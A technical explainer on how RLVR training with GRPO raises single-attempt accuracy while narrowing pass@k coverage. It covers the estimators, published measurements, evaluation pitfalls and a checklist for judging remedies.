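# Keeping exploration alive in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

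## How RLVR can raise accuracy and narrow a model's answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and an update to the model's parameters makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Mathematics problems with definite answers and programming tasks with unit tests suit the method because nobody has to grade the answers by hand. The gains can be large. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the AI company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, reports that training raised the accuracy of one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

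Those percentages describe a single attempt at each problem. With hundreds of attempts, the ranking can reverse. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions once the number of attempts grows large. The base model is the model an RLVR run starts from, whether or not it has been instruction-tuned. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gave an early sign of this when it found that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote among K answers but not the chance that at least one of the K was right. Researchers still dispute how far the pattern extends. The survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, contrasts it with other work in which trained models produced solutions that their base models lacked.

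### One training step

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling program draws one. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy and write it π<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for its parameters. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model during training.

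Most studies in this field use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, or a variant of it. At each step, the training program takes a problem q and samples a group of G rollouts, o<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>G</sub>, from a frozen copy of the current model, π<sub>old</sub>. DeepSeek used 16 rollouts per problem and 32 problems per update for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The checker then gives each rollout a reward r<sub>i</sub>, typically 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. It does not assess the reasoning, so a rollout with a faulty argument still gets full reward if its final answer is right.

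Next comes the advantage, which expresses how much better or worse a rollout did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87 and the other fifteen get about −0.26 each, so a rare success is strongly reinforced. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes no reward signal to the step.

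The last stage changes the token probabilities. Every token in a rollout inherits the rollout's advantage, and its sign decides the direction: positive makes the token more likely in that context, negative less likely. To keep track of how far a token has already moved, GRPO uses the importance ratio, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it:

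$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

The symbol o<sub>i,t</sub> stands for the t-th token of rollout i, and s<sub>i,t</sub> for everything the model has read by then, which is the problem q and the earlier tokens of the rollout, o<sub>i,<t</sub>. The ratio starts at 1. It drifts away from 1 because training programs often reuse one round of sampling for several updates; DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each. The update raises the following objective:

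$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{G\,|o_i|}\right]$$

The expectation 𝔼 averages over problems and sampled groups, and |o<sub>i</sub>| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Together with the minimum, it removes the incentive to push a token's probability further in the direction its advantage favours once the ratio has passed the limit on that side. With ε = 0.2, a common default, the term for a token in a correct rollout gives no further incentive to raise its probability once the token is 20% more likely than when it was sampled. Because the limit is proportional, a rare token's probability can rise less in absolute terms than a common token's before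 reaching it.

D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, often the base model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the term on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point.

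### Entropy and pass@k

Two quantities serve to describe what such training does to the range of a model's answers. Policy entropy is the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a study of training without external rewards, writes it out in full; in the notation used above it reads

$$H(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\sum_{v\in V}\pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})\right]$$

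where V is the vocabulary and the expectation averages over problems q and answers o sampled from the model. A position where one token has all the probability contributes zero. A position with two equally likely tokens contributes log 2, about 0.69. Entropy collapse is a fast fall of this average towards zero during training. The developers of *DAPO* met it in their first GRPO runs, where the rollouts within some groups became nearly identical.

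Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt, all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the figure for a benchmark is the mean over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Coverage means pass@k at large k, which here is 128 or more unless a study stops lower, and narrowing means a fall in coverage below that of the base model.

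Entropy is easy to record during training, but it is a poor stand-in for coverage. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy may fall because the model stops producing errors, redundant phrasings of one solution, or correct methods worth keeping, and that the overall number cannot distinguish these cases. High entropy can also come from many different wrong answers. Pass@k avoids this ambiguity because it counts only answers the checker accepts, though measuring it takes many samples.

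### Two problems, before and after

Accuracy can rise while coverage falls, even on a benchmark of two problems. Before training, the model solves problem A with probability 0.3 per attempt and problem B with probability 0.02. Training raises the probability of solving A to 0.9 and reduces that of solving B to zero.

| Attempts (k) | A before | A after | B before | B after | Mean before | Mean after |
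|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.994 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

Mean pass@1 almost triples, from 0.16 to 0.45, but mean pass@256 halves, from about 0.997 to 0.50. The trained model has the higher mean pass@k only up to k = 6. The large gain on A adds nothing at k = 256 because the base model was already certain to solve A at least once in 256 attempts, whereas the loss of two percentage points on B lowers pass@256 on that problem from nearly 1 to about 0.

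Real training runs contain such pairs. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) compared ProRL-1.5B, an RLVR-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, with its base model on competition problems, taking 128 samples per problem from each model. The base model solved two of the AIME 2024 problems in 14 samples each. The trained model solved one of them in 105 samples and the other in none, so the starting success rate alone did not determine whether a problem's success rate would rise or fall.

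B can get worse even though a group of wrong answers produces no reward signal, partly because all problems share the same parameters, so an update that helps A also changes the answers to B. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves for an idealized model of training that no narrowing would occur if each problem had its own policy. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training makes some previously unsolved problems solvable within 256 samples, while others stop being solvable. A benchmark average hides these opposite changes.

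### Why coverage matters

Someone who asks a model for only one answer might reasonably accept the trade in the table. Coverage matters to users who can sample many answers and have a program pick out a correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with tests, with one sample and 56% with 250. The benefit depends heavily on the program that checks the answers. On tasks without such a program, majority voting and reward models (networks trained to score answers) stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though correct answers may have been among them.

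Extra samples help most on boundary problems, such as Problem B, which the base model solves rarely but often enough for repeated sampling to find a correct answer. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, observes that extra samples add little where the first answer is usually right, and cannot help where the model never produces a right one.

Coverage also limits what further training can achieve, because GRPO can reinforce only the correct answers it samples. At a success rate of 0.02, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one correct answer about 28% of the time. The other 72% of groups are entirely wrong and provide no direct training signal on the problem. The rare successes carry a large advantage, so B could still improve. If its success rate reaches zero, no group will contain a correct answer unless training on other problems makes one possible again.

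### The remedies, by the part of the step they change

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts the existing remedies into entropy regularization, direct optimization of pass@k, and changes to the training setup or data. Grouping them by stage of the training step gives finer categories and shows what a developer would have to alter.

Several families of methods change the reward or the advantage. One version of pass@k training, from *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025), forms sets of k rollouts and rewards the whole set if any rollout in it is correct. Diversity rewards give a correct rollout more credit when it is rare in its group or differs from the other correct ones. Sign weighting increases the influence of incorrect rollouts on the update relative to correct ones.

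Other families leave the scoring alone and change the objective or the update. An entropy bonus adds policy entropy to the objective, multiplied by a coefficient that *CE-GPPO* (2025) describes as controlling the balance between exploration and exploitation. Clipping changes move the bounds 1 − ε and 1 + ε, often so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise further. Token-level restraints weaken the updates on the tokens that lower entropy most. Anchoring penalizes movement away from the base model, on all problems or only on those at risk. Long-run recipes combine several of these changes and also alter the choice of problems, the number of rollouts or the length of training.

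Two remedies with the same aim can behave differently because they act at different points in the training update. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that the strength of exploration needed to prevent collapse depends on where in the update it is applied. The study used a related method, which rewards agreement with the majority answer instead of using a checker. In that study, an exploration bonus raised pass@32 but lowered pass@1, compared with the same training without it.

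### Three standards of success

Papers that propose a remedy usually compare it with plain GRPO, the same training without the remedy. Beating plain GRPO is the weakest standard for coverage, because a model can do so and still solve fewer problems than its base model. The stronger standards are preserving coverage, which means ending with about as much as the base model, and raising it, which means ending with more.

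A small difference in pass@256 can separate a remedy that only reduces the narrowing from one that preserves the base model's coverage. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH-Test with up to 256 samples per problem. The base model had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1%. Plain GRPO raised pass@1 to 25.1% but had a pass@256 of 68.3%. A version that anchors the model to its base on problems where eight base-model samples contained no correct answer reached 29.0% and 73.0%. A remedy with a pass@256 of 68.8% would have beaten plain GRPO but still fallen short of the base model, one at about 69% would have preserved coverage, and the anchored version raised it. The figures for trained models are averages over three runs, which varied by 0.6 to 0.7 points at k = 256. Plain GRPO's shortfall of 0.8 points is therefore barely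 larger than the variation between runs, while the anchored model's lead of 3.9 points over the base model is well above it.

Even an increase in coverage is weaker evidence of new ability than it may seem, because coverage can rise on problems the base model already solved occasionally. For example, if training raises a problem's success rate from 0.002 to 0.01, its pass@256 rises from 0.40 to 0.92. Zhou states that the method used to train the anchored model does not discover kinds of solution that the base model lacks.

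## Measuring coverage before and after training

Nobody can observe a model's true success probability on a problem, so evaluators estimate pass@k from samples. They draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. The standard estimator is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one correct answer:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

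The denominator is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The numerator is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers, so it is zero when fewer than k answers are wrong.

Suppose that 2 of 8 answers are correct and k is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight answers and 15 ways to choose four of the six wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786. Substituting the observed success rate of 2/8 for p in 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> gives only 0.684. This shortcut is too low on average because (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> is convex in p, so random errors in p raise its mean. The estimator above is unbiased because any k independent answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and averaging over many sets of k does not change that expectation.

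An unbiased estimate can still be noisy, and the noise is worst when n equals k. There is then only one set of k answers, so the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 if none is. For example, if a model solves a problem with probability 0.005 per attempt, its true pass@256 is 0.72. An estimate from 256 samples would be 1 about 72% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation would be 0.45. Estimating pass@256 from 1,024 samples would reduce it to about 0.17.

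Adding problems to the benchmark can be a better use of computing power than drawing more samples per problem. The result depends partly on which problems happen to be in the benchmark, and only a larger benchmark reduces that source of error. Yang simulated this tradeoff for one pair of models with a budget of about a million answers. Using 4,000 problems, with 128 samples per problem from each model, gave an 88% chance of detecting the trained model's loss of coverage, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems and 512 samples.

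Extrapolating a pass@k curve beyond n samples is unreliable. In 256 samples, a model will usually produce no correct answer to a problem whether its success probability is 0.001 or 0.00001. With 4,096 samples, as Yang points out, the model would solve the easier problem 98% of the time and the harder one 4%.

### The study by Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues applied this estimator to pairs of models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they compared the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with versions that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained with GRPO. They also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with strong competition results. The mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the AMC and AIME competitions, and included MATH500, Minerva and an olympiad set. Outside mathematics, they tested two code models,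 of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as input.

Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. The sampling temperature was 0.6; lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens more strongly. Top-p was 0.95, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long, or about 32,000 for the larger code model. The largest k was 128 on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva and 1,024 on AMC and AIME.

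The base models overtook the trained ones once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues set n to the largest k in each curve, so at the right-hand end of every curve, where the base models lead, each problem's score is either 0 or 1.

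They then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with each of six algorithms, using 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH for training and 821 for testing. Only PPO trains a second network to estimate the comparison value for the advantage. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
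| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

These results are less uniform than the curves for the public models. On the Omni-MATH test set, three of the six algorithms finished 0.1 to 0.6 points (one to five problems) above the base model. The effect of longer training is stronger evidence. Between steps 150 and 450 of GRPO, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points while pass@256 fell by 4.4, to 5.2 points (about 43 problems) below the base model.

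Zhou later reported the same figures, to one decimal place, for the base model and for GRPO at 150 steps on the Omni-MATH test set, although Zhou's GRPO figures are averages over three training runs. Separate runs would rarely match this closely, so it is safer not to count the two papers as independent measurements of plain GRPO.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether low output entropy alone explained the trained model's lower pass@k. They raised its temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, at about 0.9 on the AMC problems. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy at test time explains only part of the gap.

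Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, stayed clearly above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along the whole pass@k curve. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can introduce new ways of solving problems, whereas the RLVR methods they tested mostly make existing ones more frequent.

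### The objection that large k rewards guessing

With enough attempts, a model is likely to guess some right answers by luck, and pass@k counts them as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models do not guess uniformly, but a base model whose wrong answers are more varied than the trained model's might still reach more right answers by chance.

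Yue and colleagues anticipated this and manually checked the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, they examined problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. At least one correct answer had sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without showing any reasoning. They then found sound reasoning for 5 of 6 rarely solved problems for the base model (leaving out an ambiguous case) and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The GSM8K check is reassuring about grade-school problems, but six competition problems are too few to settle the question for hard ones.

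*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the reasoning as well as the answer. Its metric, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same estimator, but c is the number of answers for which both the result and the chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning) are correct. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had correct reasoning, the estimate at k = 4 would drop from 0.786 to 0.5.

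They expect RLVR to do better on this metric even though its reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. If sound arguments lead to the right answer more often than flawed ones, they will on average receive a positive advantage and flawed ones a negative one. They concede that this fails when a flawed habit happens to produce right answers.

To test the idea, they compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B at up to 1,024 samples. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of reasoning several times, and they reported results for accepting a chain if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model now led at every k. The lead was largest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH500 and AMC23. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found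 their 9-point gap for a different 32B model.

The main question is how far to trust the judge. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some of its verdicts on difficult problems, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes in both directions and that they tested few models. A large k also magnifies these mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts each flawed argument with an independent 5% probability, a problem with 20 lucky answers has a 64% chance of counting as solved. The strictest rule reduces this risk but may reject sound arguments, which are already scarce on the problems where coverage is in doubt.

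Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, leave the reasoning unscored and ask for reliability instead. Their Cover@τ is the fraction of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. If G(τ) stands for that fraction, pass@k is a weighted average of it:

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

At k = 1 every threshold has the same weight, which gives ordinary accuracy. At k = 256, 95% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.012, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the model can solve a problem at all.

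In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples the base model solved every test problem, but this shows little about its reasoning because it could have found the answers by guessing. On a harder version of the test, the base model still led at thresholds below 0.01, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 0.025. Averaged over five tasks of this kind, the base model solved 14.9% of problems at a threshold of 0.2, compared with 22.7% for the GRPO model. At a threshold of 0.8, the figures were 1.1% and 12.0%.

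A reliability threshold filters out many lucky guesses, but it can also hide the loss of problems that the model rarely solved before training. In the earlier two-problem example, where the success rate rose from 0.3 to 0.9 on A and fell from 0.02 to zero on B, Cover@0.01 falls from 1 to 0.5, Cover@0.2 stays at 0.5, and Cover@0.5 rises from 0 to 0.5. Cover@0.2 does not show the loss of B, although a user with a checker and 256 samples would notice it. The metric therefore complements pass@k in judging a remedy for narrowing but cannot replace it.

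Defenders of pass@k can also point to programming, where passing a full set of unit tests by luck is close to impossible. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing of curves in programming. Yang's later code results are less supportive, because two 1.5B models trained with RLVR showed no statistically supported loss against their base model on 542 programming problems with an 8,000-token limit.

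### Repeat measurements in 2026

Error bars drawn separately at each k cannot establish that two curves cross, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers. Yang therefore works with the difference between the two models on each problem, averaged over the m problems in the benchmark:

$$\hat D(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k}_i^{\,\mathrm{RL}} - \widehat{\mathrm{pass@}k}_i^{\,\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

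To estimate how much this curve would change with other problems, the procedure draws a random number for each problem and multiplies the problem's deviation from the average by that number at every k. It does this 4,000 times, and the spread of the results gives a band meant to contain the whole true curve with 95% confidence. Yang accepts a crossover only if the entire band lies above zero at some k and below zero at a larger one.

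Few published crossovers met this standard. Yang re-evaluated nine public models, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems. The curves for all four crossed visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the 7B model passed the test, and only narrowly. It failed after a correction for testing several models. But a failed test is weak evidence that a model kept its coverage. For ProRL-1.5B, another of the nine models, the design had only a 21% chance of detecting the estimated loss, and a reliable test would have needed 8,000 problems.

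Larger or cleaner tests did find small losses. On 1,060 new competition problems, with up to 128 samples and a 32,000-token limit, DeepScaleR-1.5B and ProRL-1.5B ended about 2 points below their shared base model. The results did not support a loss for two 7B models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B.

Yang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four GRPO settings and measured the results directly up to k = 4,096 on 3,000 problems. All four models fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at k = 4,096, though only one of the four crossovers met the strict criterion. A model fine-tuned on written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at k = 4,096, which agrees with the earlier contrast between RLVR and distillation.

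In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. The trained model scored lower than its base model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons, but they did not test larger k. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), plain RLVR raised pass@256 for some combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it for others, with a slight loss on average.

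Narrowing therefore does occur, but it varies in size and is often much smaller than the 9-point loss on Minerva. The base models in the studies by Yang and by Ba and colleagues come mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, which date from 2024 and early 2025. These studies don't establish whether newer models lose as much coverage.

### How a claimed rise can mislead

Coverage losses are often only a few points, so a flaw in the evaluation can easily make a remedy appear to raise coverage. A short limit on answer length can do this, because base models often write longer answers than their trained versions, and an answer cut off before reaching a result counts as wrong. With an 8,000-token limit, Yang found that the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and the trained model in 12.2%, and the trained model stayed ahead at every k up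 to 64. With a 32,000-token limit, those shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the trained model showed a supported loss on the same 1,000 problems.

In an extreme case, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens. One trained version scored 38 points higher at k = 128, but much of that difference may come from having learned to end its answers.

Temperature can also bias the comparison. Yue and colleagues found that their base model's results worsened above a temperature of 1.0, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable, so a comparison at a high temperature would favour training. Trained models have a best temperature too. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning had a pass@256 of 58.3% on 120 AIME problems at temperature 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. This 3-point range is larger than the gains reported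 for many remedies. If a paper tunes the temperature for its own method but leaves the base model at a default value, the rise it reports could come from the tuning.

Coverage has almost no room to rise on a saturated benchmark. The base model in the table above already solved 96.2% of the MATH500 problems at k = 256, leaving only 19 of the 500 unsolved. GRPO's one-point gain after 150 steps is a net gain of five problems. All six algorithms beat the base model on MATH500, but three fell below it on the harder Omni-MATH problems.

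Small test sets create the opposite difficulty, because a large percentage change can represent very few problems. On the 30 problems of one AIME year, a 10-point gain is a net gain of three. If n equals k, each model has either solved a problem or not, and a sign test can compare them. The test excludes the problems on which the models agree and calculates how often chance alone would split the rest at least as unevenly. In the most favourable case, three problems gained and none lost, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 0.25. With four gained and one lost, it is 0.375. A p-value below the customary 0.05 requires at least six gains and no losses, or 20 points. In the AIME results of Yue and colleagues, the model lost four problems after training and gained none. The p-value is 0.125, so that comparison alone would not establish narrowing either.

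None of these tests accounts for variation between training runs. If the standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points across Zhou's runs is typical, this variation alone gives the difference between one run of a remedy and one run of plain GRPO a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. A lead of about one point could then easily disappear in a second pair of runs.

### A checklist for judging a remedy

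1. Compare three models: the remedy, plain GRPO and the exact checkpoint from which both started.
2. Give all three the same problems, prompt, checker and number of samples, and look at the whole pass@k curve up to the largest k in the claim. Do not accept values of k beyond the number of samples drawn.
3. Find out what share of each model's answers hit the token limit. If the base model's share is much higher, repeat the comparison with a longer limit.
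4. Tune the temperature separately for every model, the base model included. Use other problems for this and for choosing the training checkpoint.
5. Prefer a benchmark with many hundreds of problems, some of which the base model still fails at the largest k. Exclude problems that appear in the training data.
6. Count the problems gained and lost against the base model, and test the paired difference. A paper that claims a crossover needs a band that covers all values of k together.
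7. Ask for at least three training runs of the remedy and of plain GRPO, with the variation between them.
8. Where the possible answers are few, read the reasoning behind the rarest successes or repeat the comparison on code with thorough unit tests.
9. If a paper sorts problems by the base model's success rate, check that it used separate samples for sorting and for scoring, as Zhou did.
10. Accept a claim of raised coverage only if the whole confidence interval for the difference from the base model lies above zero at large k. For preserved coverage, the interval must also rule out a loss large enough to matter. A non-significant difference on 30 problems cannot do that.

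## Finding which problems are lost and why

A falling pass@k curve shows the size of a loss but not its cause, and different causes call for different remedies. Per-problem results help narrow down the cause by showing which problems the base model solved and the trained model does not, how often the base model solved them, and what its correct answers looked like.

### Four classes of problem

Zhou sorts problems by p, the base model's success rate per attempt.

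| Class | Base success rate p | Base pass@256 | Groups of 8 with no correct rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 0.6 | 1.00 | under 0.1% |
| Reachable | 0.10 to 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.1% to 43% |
| Boundary | about 0.002 to 0.10 | 0.40 to 1.00 | 43% to 98.4% |
| Out of reach | below about 0.002 | 0.40 or less | over 98.4% |

If p is the observed share of correct answers among 256, a problem with no correct answers is out of reach, one with 1 to 25 is boundary, and one with 26 or more is reachable.

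The "before" score has to come from a second set of 256 base-model answers. Otherwise, every boundary problem would start with a score of 1 by construction, and later chance failures would look like losses.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* gives a test for individual problems. Suppose that a model finds c correct answers among 256 at one checkpoint and none at another. If its success rate has not changed, the probability that all c fall on that side is

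$$P(c) = \frac{\binom{256}{c}}{\binom{512}{c}}$$

Suppose the same number of answers is sampled before and after training, and training does not change the success rate on a problem. Each correct answer is then equally likely to come from either sample, so the probability that all of them come from the first is 0.50 for one correct answer, about 0.25 for two and about 0.03 for five. A drop from one correct answer to none is therefore no evidence of a loss, but a drop from five to none is fairly good evidence.

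### Where plain GRPO loses problems

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain GRPO three times and tested each model on 3,000 held-out problems. On the boundary problems, pass@256 fell by an average of 39 points (36 to 42 across the runs). On the Omni-MATH test set as a whole, it fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%.

Losses concentrate somewhat in the boundary class because of how pass@k is defined. A problem's pass@256 drops below 0.9 only if its success rate falls below 0.009. A reachable problem's success rate would have to fall at least elevenfold to get there, while that of a boundary problem starting at 0.02 would have to fall little more than twofold.

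The 39-point fall on boundary problems is harder to reconcile with the overall fall of only 0.8 points. Easy and reachable problems have no room to gain at k = 256, and Zhou found hardly any correct answers to out-of-reach problems after training, so nothing obvious offsets the boundary losses. Without an offset, the two figures agree only if boundary problems make up about 2% of the test set. The base model's results suggest a much larger share. Its pass rate rises from 39.2% at k = 16 to 69.1% at k = 256, and reachable problems can't account for all of that rise because their pass@16 is already at least 81%, which leaves them at most 19 points to gain.

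Zhou's tables give conflicting counts of the problems that the base model solved and the trained model did not. They list an average of 654 in the boundary class but only 201 across all classes, so the two rows must cover different sets of problems or count them differently. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but it describes a release of per-problem results that would allow a recount. Until someone does one, the three runs support the direction of the boundary loss but not its size.

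### Why small groups miss rare solutions

With a success rate of 0.01 and groups of 8 rollouts, 92.3% of groups (0.99<sup>8</sup>) contain no correct rollout and so give GRPO no reward signal on the problem. Another 7.5% contain exactly one, and 0.3% contain more. GRPO reinforces a rare success strongly, but only when one is sampled.

A problem can go without a correct rollout for much of a training run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse* used 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems, with 8 rollouts per problem in each epoch, for a total of 160 per problem. Among problems whose success rate stayed at 0.01, 67% would produce no correct rollout in the first five epochs, and 20% would produce none in all 20. Meanwhile, updates on other problems keep changing the shared parameters, which Zhou argues can make a rare solution even rarer before training can reinforce it.

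Zhou did not measure the drift directly, but the losses on held-out problems are consistent with it. Training never sampled rollouts for the 3,000 test problems, so their success rates must have changed through the shared parameters. The group calculation explains only why similar training problems do so little to correct the drift.

In a single control run, Zhou excluded every training problem that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts, about 70% of the training set. Boundary pass@256 still fell by 12 points, so training on the remaining, mostly easier problems causes some loss by itself. But it fell by 39 points when all problems were included. If groups from hard problems mostly carry no signal, it is unclear why they would account for the other 27 points. Excluding them also reduced the total amount of training, which may explain part of the difference.

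### The two-mode model

Zhou formalizes the argument by dividing the base model's answers to a problem into two modes, one always correct and one always wrong, so the probability w of the correct mode equals the success rate p.

With unlimited samples, training would favour the correct mode however rare it was. If training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the base model, the new probability of a correct answer is

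$$w' = \frac{w\,e^{1/\beta}}{w\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - w}$$

The resulting success rate is higher than the original rate w for any w between 0 and 1. If e<sup>1/β</sup> is 100, a success rate of 0.01 rises to about 0.50. Something else must therefore cause the narrowing, and Zhou attributes it to the small number of samples.

The model then assumes that training commits entirely to one mode. If w is at or above some threshold τ, the trained model is always right, and if w is below τ, it is always wrong. The change in pass@k is

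$$\Delta_k = \begin{cases} (1-w)^k & \text{if } w \ge \tau \\ -\left[1-(1-w)^k\right] & \text{if } w < \tau \end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.05, a problem at w = 0.3 gains 0.70 at k = 1 and almost nothing at k = 256. A problem at w = 0.02 loses 0.02 at k = 1 and 0.994 at k = 256. Averaging the two gives crossing curves like those in the two-problem example at the start.

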